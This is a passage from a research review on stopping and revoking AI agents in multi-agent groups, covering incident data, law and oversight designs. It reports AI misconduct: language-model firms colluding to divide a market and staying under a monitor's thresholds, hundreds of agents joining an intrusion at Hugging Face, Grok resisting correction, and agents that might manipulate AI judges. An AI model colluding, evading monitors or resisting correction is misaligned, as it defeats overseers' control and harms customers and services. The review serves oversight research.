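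The largest gap is that most of the behavioural tests cover a single agent with simulated tools and colleagues. None of the experiments described here withdrew one agent's delegation to another while both kept running, then checked whether the work under that delegation stopped, the other planner's work continued and the shared record stayed usable. An overseer could test this with harmless tasks before admitting any outside agent to a group.

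*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes software that rebuilds a reported incident offline, along with a copy that lacks only the suspected cause. It reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications. Agents built on five current models made the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, but rarely caused harm when the suspected cause was absent. In most of the incidents that had done real damage, the agent overlooked an ordinary hazard while doing its job, with no attacker or resistance involved. A warning that named the hazard reduced the harm with all five models. In such cases, the overseer might do better to correct the agent's instructions than to remove the agent. The method can only rebuild incidents that someone noticed and reported, so the sample would not include an agent that concealed what it had done.

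## What incidents and existing law show about stopping agents from outside

To stop a harmful agent outside the laboratory, somebody needs a working stop control, but must also notice the harm, work out which agent is responsible and have the legal power to step in. Incident reports give a rough idea of how often this happens in time, and statutes show who holds the power. Neither covers much about agents that delegate to one another, so they offer little evidence on how to limit a stop to the right part of a group or how to repair shared records.

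### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. That copy held 1,480 incidents, going back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop a coding scheme and coded the other 1,400. The AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of those, which left 1,213.

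Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. They read the same reports on each incident and answered the same questions without seeing each other's answers. The main questions were what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agentic systems or physical harm.

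In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The table breaks down the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer, withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff worked in real time | 32 |

Agencies, courts and infrastructure providers are the closest equivalents to an outside overseer. Together they stopped 133 systems, or 11% of the total.

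Withdrawing an agent after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, but this distinction is hard to apply. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez's data record no stop. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, does count as a stop.

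### Missing authority and missing means

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases where no stop occurred, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. The technology existed in 506 of these, but nobody had the authority to require its use. In the remaining 126, someone would have had to build the technology.

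COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, illustrates a lack of authority to stop a system. American courts used it in bail and sentencing for years while critics documented its errors and racial bias. Switching it off would have been technically easy, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor any other institution stopped it.

The balance changes sharply with the kind of harm and system.

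| Harm or system | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share where authority was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Only 6 of the 30 cases in the last row involved software agents like A or C, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. A car that fails to see a lorry needs better sensors, which has little to do with revoking a delegation. So although the row seems to show that agents mainly lack technical stops, the data can't establish whether law or engineering is the bigger obstacle for groups of software agents.

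The incident records contain even less about agents that resist being stopped. Perez identifies two such cases: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the Grok chatbot, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither clearly shows a system trying to protect itself. Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic ones, though Perez warns that the coding of autonomy was among the least reliable.

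### How far to trust the figures

The 80% is not a failure rate for stop controls, because the database rarely records their successes. When a fence blocks a bad payment, there is usually no harm to report. The database is also skewed towards recent and visible harms such as deepfakes.

Using models to code the incidents adds further uncertainty. In about 80% of the retained incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in about 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and only 0.32 for the second. Even when the models agreed, their coding was not always reliable. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases of this kind and changed the coding in 5.

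The finding that authority was usually missing is weaker than the finding that nothing stopped the system. There is no agreement figure for the split between authority and means. The finding also depends on a convention that counted harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as missing authority, on the ground that victims chiefly lacked a legal duty and a remedy that worked across borders. Perez acknowledges that many of these cases could instead count as missing technical means, because platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance. Moving 191 of the 236 informational cases from missing authority to missing means would be enough to reverse the overall majority.

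### June 2026: a stop that reached everyone

Two events in the summer of 2026 happened too late to be in that copy of the database, but they are more informative about outside control than most of its entries.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to selected security teams and infrastructure companies. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

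The government has not published the directive, and Perez reconstructs it from Anthropic's statements and press reports. Officials cited a demonstrated bypass of Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Access came back in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

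This was over-revocation on a huge scale, and no calculation over a delegation graph would have prevented it, because the order depended on a fact about users that the company could not establish. An overseer who may have to exclude agents by owner, country or underlying model needs to record those details when admitting them. If a regulator banned a particular model and nobody knew which models agents A, B, C and D ran on, the overseer would have to suspend all four.

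The case also shows that an outside authority can make a developer act quickly and against its wishes. But the order went to a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, so the case is not evidence of how a model would respond to such an order.

### July 2026: a stop before anyone knew whose agents they were

In July, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security team used its own agents to detect and stop the intrusion, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents four days later and announced this on 21 July.

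OpenAI first described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its goal in a test. Later reports, one from OpenAI and another from outside investigators at METR and Redwood Research, found instead that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that 700 of them had joined the attack.

Stopping an effect and removing an agent therefore need different information. Hugging Face only had to recognise that the activity was hostile and block it on its own computers. A fence can likewise refuse a request without establishing who is ultimately behind it. But blocking the intruders at one company did not change their standing anywhere else. Before they could be removed, somebody with control over the agents had to identify them. The early mistake about their number shows that a hasty attribution can miss most of a group. If an overseer had relied on the first account and removed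 only one agent, hundreds of others would have kept their access.

The episode is a weak basis for optimism about detection because it involves only one company noticing one attack. It doesn't show how many similar intrusions other companies have missed.

On 16 November the State of California sued OpenAI over this and other alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case may clarify what developers owe to outsiders, but a judgment years later will not help a company stop an attack in progress.

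### Whether a service may shut an agent out

Few people would dispute that Hugging Face had the right to defend its own machines against a break-in. A service's right to exclude an agent that is doing no obvious damage is less certain, at least in the United States. Perez expects disputes there over blocking AI agents to start from older cases about automated programs and unwanted messages.

In 2000, eBay won an injunction against a company whose program kept searching eBay's auctions after eBay had tried to block it. But in 2003, California's highest court refused Intel a similar injunction against a former employee's emails, because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked.

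The dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a firm that collected data from public profiles, lasted more than five years. When LinkedIn blocked hiQ's program, hiQ obtained a court order against the block, and a federal appeals court upheld the order twice. LinkedIn won only in 2022, when a court enforced LinkedIn's user agreement and hiQ accepted a permanent ban.

These cases suggest that the terms on which D joins the group should give the overseer and each connected service an express right to suspend it. A dispute about D's removal would then start from a contract instead of the law of trespass. D's owner could still sue, but a judge would be less likely to order the group to let D back in while the case continues.

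### What developers describe in public

Before admitting an agent, an overseer will want to know how its maker would stop it and repair the damage, but public documents are often no help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviewed 63 public items about agent systems, looking for clear descriptions of how agents act and how people can check, correct or challenge those actions. The items were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

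| What the item clearly described | Items out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the software controls access to tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent does | 37 |
| Where checkpoints come in the process | 6 |
| Whether whoever checks the result is independent | 4 |
| Recovery, such as undoing or repairing an action | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose items that described the software in enough detail to study, so the sample isn't representative and, if anything, should favour well-documented systems. The review also covers only public information. A company may have a rollback procedure it has never published, and researchers seldom have reason to describe an appeals process in a paper. The two figures at the bottom are therefore poor estimates of how many systems can recover from a mistake or handle a complaint.

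They still matter to an outsider who has nothing else to rely on. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator may hold a full technical record while the person whose booking an agent cancelled has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to have it corrected. They propose following a single action through permission, execution, record, checkpoint, validation, recovery and challenge, since a company may have all of these and still fail to connect them. For instance, it might be able to restore a deleted file but not retract a message the same agent sent.

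### What the law requires

The best-known legal duty to make AI stoppable is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and essential services. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

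The Act originally applied this duty from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An overseer should check the date for a particular system before relying on the duty. A group of agents that orders supplies would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

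Even where Article 14 applies, it gives no public authority the power to press the stop button. It also doesn't define a safe state, which for an agent might mean finishing a half-made booking or cancelling it. Article 26(5) requires the business using the system to suspend it if the business has reason to think there is a risk, and to inform the provider and the authorities. But the business often depends on the provider for the information needed to recognise the risk. National regulators can order a system off the market or disable its use. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

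Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The forty include thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots. Counting those as one would raise the share with a binding requirement only from 17.5% to 25%.

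Only three of the seven deal with stopping a system while it runs: the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts. That Korean act lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. This gives agencies real power to act from outside, but it is unclear which of them would use it. Vietnam requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident, if necessary by suspending or recalling the system, and also lets state agencies order a suspension.

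California's Transparency Act has a much narrower aim but comes closer to withdrawing a single delegation edge. It requires the systems it covers to be able to mark their output as AI-generated. If a licensee removes this ability, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering the change. The licensee must then stop using the system, and public lawyers can sue to enforce this. Other licensees keep their licences. An overseer could similarly use a contract to require A's company to withdraw A's authority over C by a deadline, while B's authority over C stayed in force.

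None of these laws provides a way to coordinate stopping an agent across the several companies that usually keep it running. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene.

| Where to intervene | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Business using the agent | Attempts through another tool or route |
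| The server running the agent's program | That business or a cloud company | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and its pending requests |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips that customers already have |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Anything the agent has set going elsewhere |

Cutting the power may also damage the logs an auditor needs. No law in the survey covers servers, processors or the electricity supply, and none provides for stopping an agent in several places at once. If D runs on a rented server and uses a third company's model, the overseer may need separate agreements with D's owner, the cloud company and the model provider.

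Past enforcement also shows how hard it is to verify that a company has carried out an order. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, which gave it a strong reason to be honest, but outsiders had no ready way to check that nobody had kept a copy.

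### The AI Kill Switch Act and NIST

American law contains no general power to halt a running AI system. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but neither state's law authorises anyone to switch the model off. The June directive relied on export-control powers instead.

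The AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of this gap. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. This power would cover a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

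The bill is not law. In late November its main sponsor, newly elected to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both houses but the president can still veto bills. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, notes that Donald Trump threatened before the elections to become "Mr. Veto", though AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree.

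A separate Senate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, stalled in September. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, John Kennedy, asked for unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request, so the outcome is weak evidence of how a majority would vote.

Even if Congress passed the Kill Switch Act, it would not help with most removals from a group. It would apply only to developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue, and it is meant as a response to disasters. It would not help an overseer who wants to stop one agent from directing another over a budget. One provision is more relevant because it would require developers to be able to suspend an identified account or pattern of use without shutting down the whole system.

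Official technical standards could matter more for everyday revocation, but they aren't ready. NIST's risk-management framework recommends having working mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems, but it has no legal force. NIST's newer project on agent identity was at an early stage in November 2026 and had produced no binding standard.

### Why the principal may still have to pay

Even if the overseer's revocation works perfectly inside the group, the law may still hold A's company to a deal that A makes an hour later.

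Agency law distinguishes two sources of authority. *Actual authority* comes from what the principal, the person or company the agent represents, has told the agent it may do. *Apparent authority*, also called ostensible authority, comes from what the principal has led an outsider to believe the agent may do. Revocation ends actual authority at once, but apparent authority lasts as long as the outsider can still reasonably rely on the earlier impression, normally until the outsider learns of the change.

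*Law at the Speed of AI* cites the English case of *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which a husband had let a tradesman understand that his wife could buy goods on his credit. The husband then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but she kept ordering goods and the tradesman, unaware of the illness, kept supplying them. When the husband recovered, he refused to pay. The court held him liable because he had presented his wife as authorised and had never told the tradesman otherwise.

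The rule protects people who can't see inside someone else's organisation. If a principal could escape a bad bargain by citing a private revocation, nobody could safely deal with an agent without checking with the principal each time. The principal can also prevent the problem more easily, since it knows its regular suppliers and can warn them.

The rule applies only if the impression comes from the principal, so A cannot create its own authority by announcing that it has some. An outsider who has heard about the revocation, or has good reason to suspect it, loses the protection. An AI agent is not a legal person, and courts have yet to work out in detail how the doctrine applies to AI agents. But a company that deploys software to deal with the public can't expect to avoid responsibility for it easily. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible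 for its own statements.

The company's exposure grows with the agent's speed. If A places a $500 order every minute and the supplier hears about the revocation an hour later, the company may have to honour 60 orders worth $30,000. A fence on the company's own payment system would stop the money from leaving but would not cancel the debt.

### Turning revocation into notice

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to shorten this interval by building notice into the transaction. An independent registry would tie each agent to a responsible person or company, and a checkpoint in the supplier's software would verify the agent's authority before accepting an order. When the overseer revokes A's authority, the system would send the revocation straight to the suppliers' checkpoints and then record it in the registry. Each checkpoint would refuse A's orders once it received the revocation.

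The contract between the companies would require the supplier to check A's authority, and could make an entry in the registry count as notice from the moment it appears. A supplier that accepted an order after a failed check would then struggle to argue that it had relied on A reasonably. The contract would also specify who bears the loss on orders placed before the revocation reached the supplier. Timestamps would show when the revocation took legal effect, when each supplier's checkpoint received it and when that checkpoint first refused an order.

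This is a sensible answer to the problem in *Drew v Nunn*, because it tells the other side that the agent's authority has ended when it would otherwise rely on the old impression. It does not reach suppliers that have never joined the scheme. According to the proposal, a registry entry would bind them only if legislation made it count as notice to everyone. Company registers already work roughly this way for some facts about companies, but no comparable register exists for agents' authority. The proposal also lists empirical validation as an open question, so there is no evidence yet of how quickly revocations would arrive or how many companies would take part.

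Under the proposal, a revocation takes effect only after any period the contract allows for fixing a breach has ended. That delay is reasonable when A's owner has missed a reporting deadline, but it would be dangerous if an attacker had control of A. The contract should therefore let the overseer suspend A immediately and apply the waiting period only to permanent removal.

Until such a scheme exists, an overseer can reduce the risk in simpler ways. It can keep a list of everyone A has dealt with and write to them on the day of the revocation. It can give A a credential that shows when its authority expires, so that a supplier who looks at it knows when to ask again. It can also make large orders conditional on confirmation from someone other than A, provided suppliers know about this condition before they deal with A.

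### Notice, appeal and reinstatement for deployers

Fast revocation also creates a risk for deployers, the businesses that use agents. A wrongful suspension can halt deliveries or leave customers without a service, so it may harm people other than the agent's owner. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June, although most had nothing to do with the bypass. These human losses are enough to justify a fair procedure, whatever an agent's own interests may be.

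The Kill Switch Act contains the beginnings of an emergency power to stop AI agents. Perez proposes broader emergency powers, with tighter limits on each order.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies an order? | An incident that has already occurred | A need to prevent serious, imminent harm |
| Who receives it? | The company operating the AI | Also cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways that connect agents to tools |
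| How long does it last? | No time limit | A short period, renewable only on fresh evidence |
| How can the recipient contest it? | Ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, with a decision in five days and court review within 60 | Prompt review |
| What ends it? | No stated conditions | Conditions in the order, with a named party to certify that they are met |

The bill keeps an order in force while the company asks for reconsideration. This is the right default, but five days is a long time for a business that depends on the agent, and an order with no end date leaves the company guessing what would satisfy the government. Perez's expiry rule requires the authority to show again that the danger persists.

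Public-law rules on fair hearings usually don't bind a private company that runs its own group of agents, so deployers have only the rights in their contracts. Those contracts should require the overseer to state which agent is affected, which edge is being withdrawn and when, the rule at issue and the evidence. D's owner needs to know whether D has lost one delegation from C or its place in the group. If a full explanation would reveal how the overseer detects attacks, the overseer can give the owner a summary at first and show the rest to an independent reviewer.

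Deployers, like agents, need protection from fake stop orders. They should be able to verify who sent an order and whether the sender has authority over this particular agent.

Appeals should also be open to businesses that the order affects but doesn't name. If the overseer removed C by mistake, B's owner may have a stronger complaint than A's, because B's owner did nothing wrong and may hold records showing that C was working under B's authority at the time. Perez makes a similar point about the EU's AI Act, suggesting that credible evidence from a deployer should require the regulator to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Such evidence could support lifting a restriction as well as imposing one.

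Some services can't wait for an appeal. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, such as sorting emergency patients or authorising payments. Preparing for this also makes it easier to stop an agent, because an overseer who knows that a hospital can manage for a day without its scheduling agent has less reason to hesitate.

Reinstating an agent deserves as much planning as removing it. The June withdrawal is a reasonable model, although no statute required it. Anthropic fixed a specific fault, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages. An overseer could likewise let A read the project record first, then write to it, and only later direct C again.

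The overseer must also tell everyone who heard about the revocation that A has a new grant. Otherwise suppliers will keep refusing A's orders, and a successful appeal won't help A's owner. The contract can set in advance a daily sum that the overseer pays for work lost to a mistaken suspension. The sum should be low enough that the overseer won't hesitate in an emergency but high enough to discourage careless suspensions.

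## How oversight proposals meet the six requirements

A contract or statute can give an overseer the right to remove an agent, but the group still needs systems to do it. Several published designs offer some of these systems, though most had wider aims, such as helping strangers trust one another's agents or stopping agents from fixing prices. Each would give the overseer in the example different tools for dealing with A, B, C and D.

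### Identity and undoing actions

Chan and colleagues compare their proposal to road safety. Driver training changes how people drive, while traffic lights and licence plates apply to every driver, however well trained. Their "agent infrastructure" resembles the lights and plates because it consists of shared systems outside the agents. These systems identify who is acting, shape how agents deal with others, and respond when something goes wrong.

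The proposal starts with identity binding, which confirms who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent. The identity could stay private, held by a trusted intermediary that would disclose it for a legal claim, much as internet providers disclose customers' details in criminal investigations. Each running agent would also have its own ID, which could carry certificates about its tools or safeguards and link it to any sub-agents it creates. If an agent split a harmful job among five sub-agents, their IDs would lead back to it. An ordinary login token can't do this because it works at only one service.

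Chan and colleagues make the certificates revocable but do not specify when someone should revoke them. They also offer two more direct ways to intervene. An *oversight layer* flags a doubtful action so that a person or a trusted program can reject it. An *agent channel* gives agents a separate route into a service, which the service can close during an attack without locking out its human customers. Closing the channel would stop B, C and D as well as A. Blocking A by its ID is more precise, but still too broad if the overseer only wants to cut A off from C, because an ID identifies an agent, not a particular delegation.

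*Rollbacks* void or reverse what an agent has done. Some acts are irreversible. Chan and colleagues also point out that merchants can't plan if customers cancel their agents' orders at unpredictable rates, and that users who can reverse mistakes for free have less reason to supervise their agents. Insurance with a deductible would leave users with part of the cost. A rollback also reverses only the action itself, not the work other agents have built on it.

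An overseer with a small budget could begin with oversight layers and rollbacks, which help even if nobody else adopts them, whereas IDs are useful only once other companies recognise them.

### A market with conditions of entry

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge from a network of narrower agents that pool their skills. Nobody would have tested such a system as a whole, because nobody would have built it on purpose. The paper proposes that agents trade inside controlled markets with four layers of protection: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

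An agent could enter the market only after registering a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. This would also apply to agents created by other agents. Of all the proposals, this is the clearest example of standing granted from outside the group. Each agent would also register a role, such as data analyst, and the market's software would limit its tools and data to what that role needs.

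Before taking on a high-stakes job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently. If an agent breached trust, an automatic response could revoke its credentials, freeze its deposits and flag its entire transaction history for review. For wider problems, circuit breakers modelled on those of stock exchanges could slow one agent's requests or, at the extreme, pause all non-essential activity until someone had diagnosed and contained the problem.

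Tomašev and colleagues recognise that stopping an agent achieves little if its work continues elsewhere. They call for reliable tracking of every process the agent has started or delegated, and for a safe way to resume if the interruption was a mistake. They don't say how to meet these requirements, but Zhu and Wang's protocol of cuts, fences and receipts is one candidate.

One proposal is to charge agents for writing to shared records, with higher fees for entries that mostly repeat existing ones. This would discourage A from flooding the project record, but it would not have stopped A's invented supplier review, which was entirely new and would have incurred only a low fee.

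### Public rules and graded sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *governance graph*, a public map of the conditions an agent can be in and the permitted moves between them. The simplest version has two conditions, active and suspended. A fuller version adds warning and fined between them, and lets agents move back if they behave well or serve out their time.

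A machine-readable manifest lists the conditions an agent can be in, the moves between them, the evidence that triggers each move, and the penalties. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in agents' public actions. A second program, the Controller, then moves the agent, but only in ways the manifest allows, and records each move in a log that nobody can edit. All of this sits outside the agents. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish a norm, which tells an agent what to do, from a rule, which adds a penalty for disobeying. On this view, a prohibition in an agent's prompt is only a norm.

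The graph describes whole agents rather than delegations, so suspending C would take it away from both planners. An overseer could adapt the design by giving each delegation edge its own condition, and could then suspend the edge from A to C while keeping the edge from B to C active.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that their approach scales well. With 100 agents, someone would have to check the interactions of 4,950 pairs, whereas the graph needs checking only once. But the graph works only if its sanctions outweigh what agents can gain together, and that gain depends on how the agents combine. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows, in a small model worked out by hand, that checking agents one at a time can miss what they can do together.

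### The collusion experiment

In a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the governance graph on price-fixing. They used a Cournot market, a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms sold the same two products. One could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other's costs were the reverse.

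A language model ran each firm and was told to maximise long-run profit. The firms could not message each other, but each could see past prices and market shares. They could therefore collude by each leaving one product to the other, which would give each firm a monopoly.

The experiment compared three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion. The second put a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market in each firm's prompt. The third used the governance graph. Its Oracle was an ordinary program that applied fixed thresholds, not a language model. Fines began at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Suspension forced a firm's output to zero for a fixed time, such as five rounds.

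Each condition had 90 runs, divided equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three of which paired a model with itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run for collusion from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe). They based the score on how far the firms had specialised and how concentrated each product's market had become, compared with ordinary competition between two firms.

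| Result | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. With two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the average score was higher under the ban (3.60) than with no rules (2.93). The governance graph lowered the score in all six pairings.

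It is unclear whether suspension had anything to do with this. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines across the 90 runs, but only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough. No condition included fines without suspension, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of being suspended or fearing it.

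It can't fully separate the effect of punishment from the effect of information either. Firms under the governance graph read a notice each round that gave their current status and advised them to diversify across products, while firms under the ban read a fixed text. A condition with the notices but without the financial penalties would show how much those penalties mattered. The Oracle monitored specialisation and concentration, which also determined the score, so some firms may have learned to stay just below its thresholds. Even so, severe collusion fell from half of all runs to about one in eighteen. A drop that large is good evidence that enforced rules can change behaviour that a written rule doesn't.

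### When a sanction outweighs the gain

Pierucci and colleagues prove a simple condition for deterrence. If breaking a rule gains an agent *G* and costs it a sanction *S*, the agent ends up with *G* − *S*, which is a loss whenever *S* is larger than *G*. This assumes that every violation leads to the sanction. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues allow for missed violations by adding the probability *p* that one leads to a sanction. Deterrence then requires

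*p* × *S* ≥ *G*.

In the Cournot market, for example, the price of each product is $100 minus half the total quantity, using the demand curve from the earlier study that the experiment replicates. Two competing firms each earn about $1,444 a round. If they divide the market, with each taking one product for itself, each earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more.

| Sanction | Cost to the firm | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
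|---|---|---|
| Fine of 35% of the round's profit | $630 | 56% |
| Fine of 75% | $1,350 | 26% |
| Fine of 100% | $1,800 | 20% |
| Suspension for five rounds | At least $7,222 | 5% |

The table counts only the cost to the suspended firm, and by that measure suspension looks far more effective. In a market with two firms, suspending one gives the other a monopoly over both products. If the remaining firm can make up to 100 units a round, its most profitable prices are $72.50 and $77.50. Customers would pay $70 if the firms divided the market and about $63 if they competed, so the punishment would hurt customers more than the offence. The remaining firm would also earn $3,025 a round, more than twice its competitive profit, which gives it a strong reason to get its rival suspended on false evidence. A fine avoids both problems. It also suits a group that can't spare the offender, for example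 when suspending C would also halt B's work.

Fines only work on an agent that has a reason to avoid them. The simulated firms had one because their instructions told them to maximise profit. A fine on A would fall on its owner, who might retrain or reconfigure A, but A's behaviour might not change right away. Fines also don't deter an attacker who has taken over A and is spending someone else's money. Removal works in both cases because it blocks further action whatever the agent's goals are.

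The threat of removal has weaknesses, though. A helper created for one task has no future in the group to lose. An owner who can register a new agent the next day loses little when one is removed, which is a good reason to tie each agent to a legal identity. Pierucci and colleagues also warn that aggressive agents may treat short suspensions as a cost of doing business. In the Cournot example, a firm with only a 1% chance of being caught would expect a five-round suspension to cost it about $72, far less than the $356 it gains.

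### When no single company is in charge

The companion report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides the work of controlling agents among several companies. For traceable identity, the developer builds the system that issues credentials, the business using the agent manages them, and the cloud platform ties them to one running environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. The credentials should be narrow and short-lived, and the agent should not be able to transfer them.

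For auditability, developers should log an agent's actions, the plans it rejected and the information that influenced it. Multi-agent stability concerns failures that arise from agents' interactions even when each agent seems safe alone. Suggested controls include limits on how many agents run at once and how far they can delegate. For example, a limit of one hand-off would let A pass work to C but stop C from passing it to D.

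Interruptibility requires a stop control outside the agent's own reasoning that gives the operator several levels of response, such as slowing, pausing, isolating or shutting down the agent. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs must also reverse the agent's effects if necessary.

An overseer could copy these duties into its contracts, which is useful because the principles are not binding. But if one company developed D, a second uses it and a third hosts it, each could do its own part correctly without anyone ending D's standing in the group.

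*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act alone. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules, and none can control the whole system alone. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

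The example group would be singular if it contained only A, B and C, all run by one company. Admitting D makes it federated, so the overseer needs an agreement with D's owner before it can demand logs or a shutdown. If D hires unknown agents on the open internet, the overseer has no agreement with whoever runs them. It can still refuse their results at its own boundary, but it can't revoke their standing elsewhere. An overseer should therefore ask where an agent may send its work before admitting it.

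### AI systems as reviewers

People can't inspect thousands of agent interactions a minute, so many proposals use AI for some of the reviewing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest AI judges for contracts that pay automatically when an agent finishes a job. Ordinary software can confirm that a file arrived but not that a market analysis is good, so the judge would read the work and pass or fail it. They want independent bodies to supply the judges and warn that agents may try to manipulate the judges.

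Debate is a more elaborate method, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, on the theory that the judge will recognise a flaw more easily if an opponent points it out. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people who followed a debate between two models correctly answered 88% of questions about a story they had not read, compared with 60% without a debate. That is encouraging for questions with a known answer, but whether to expel an agent is harder to judge, especially if the debaters work with that agent or run on the same model.

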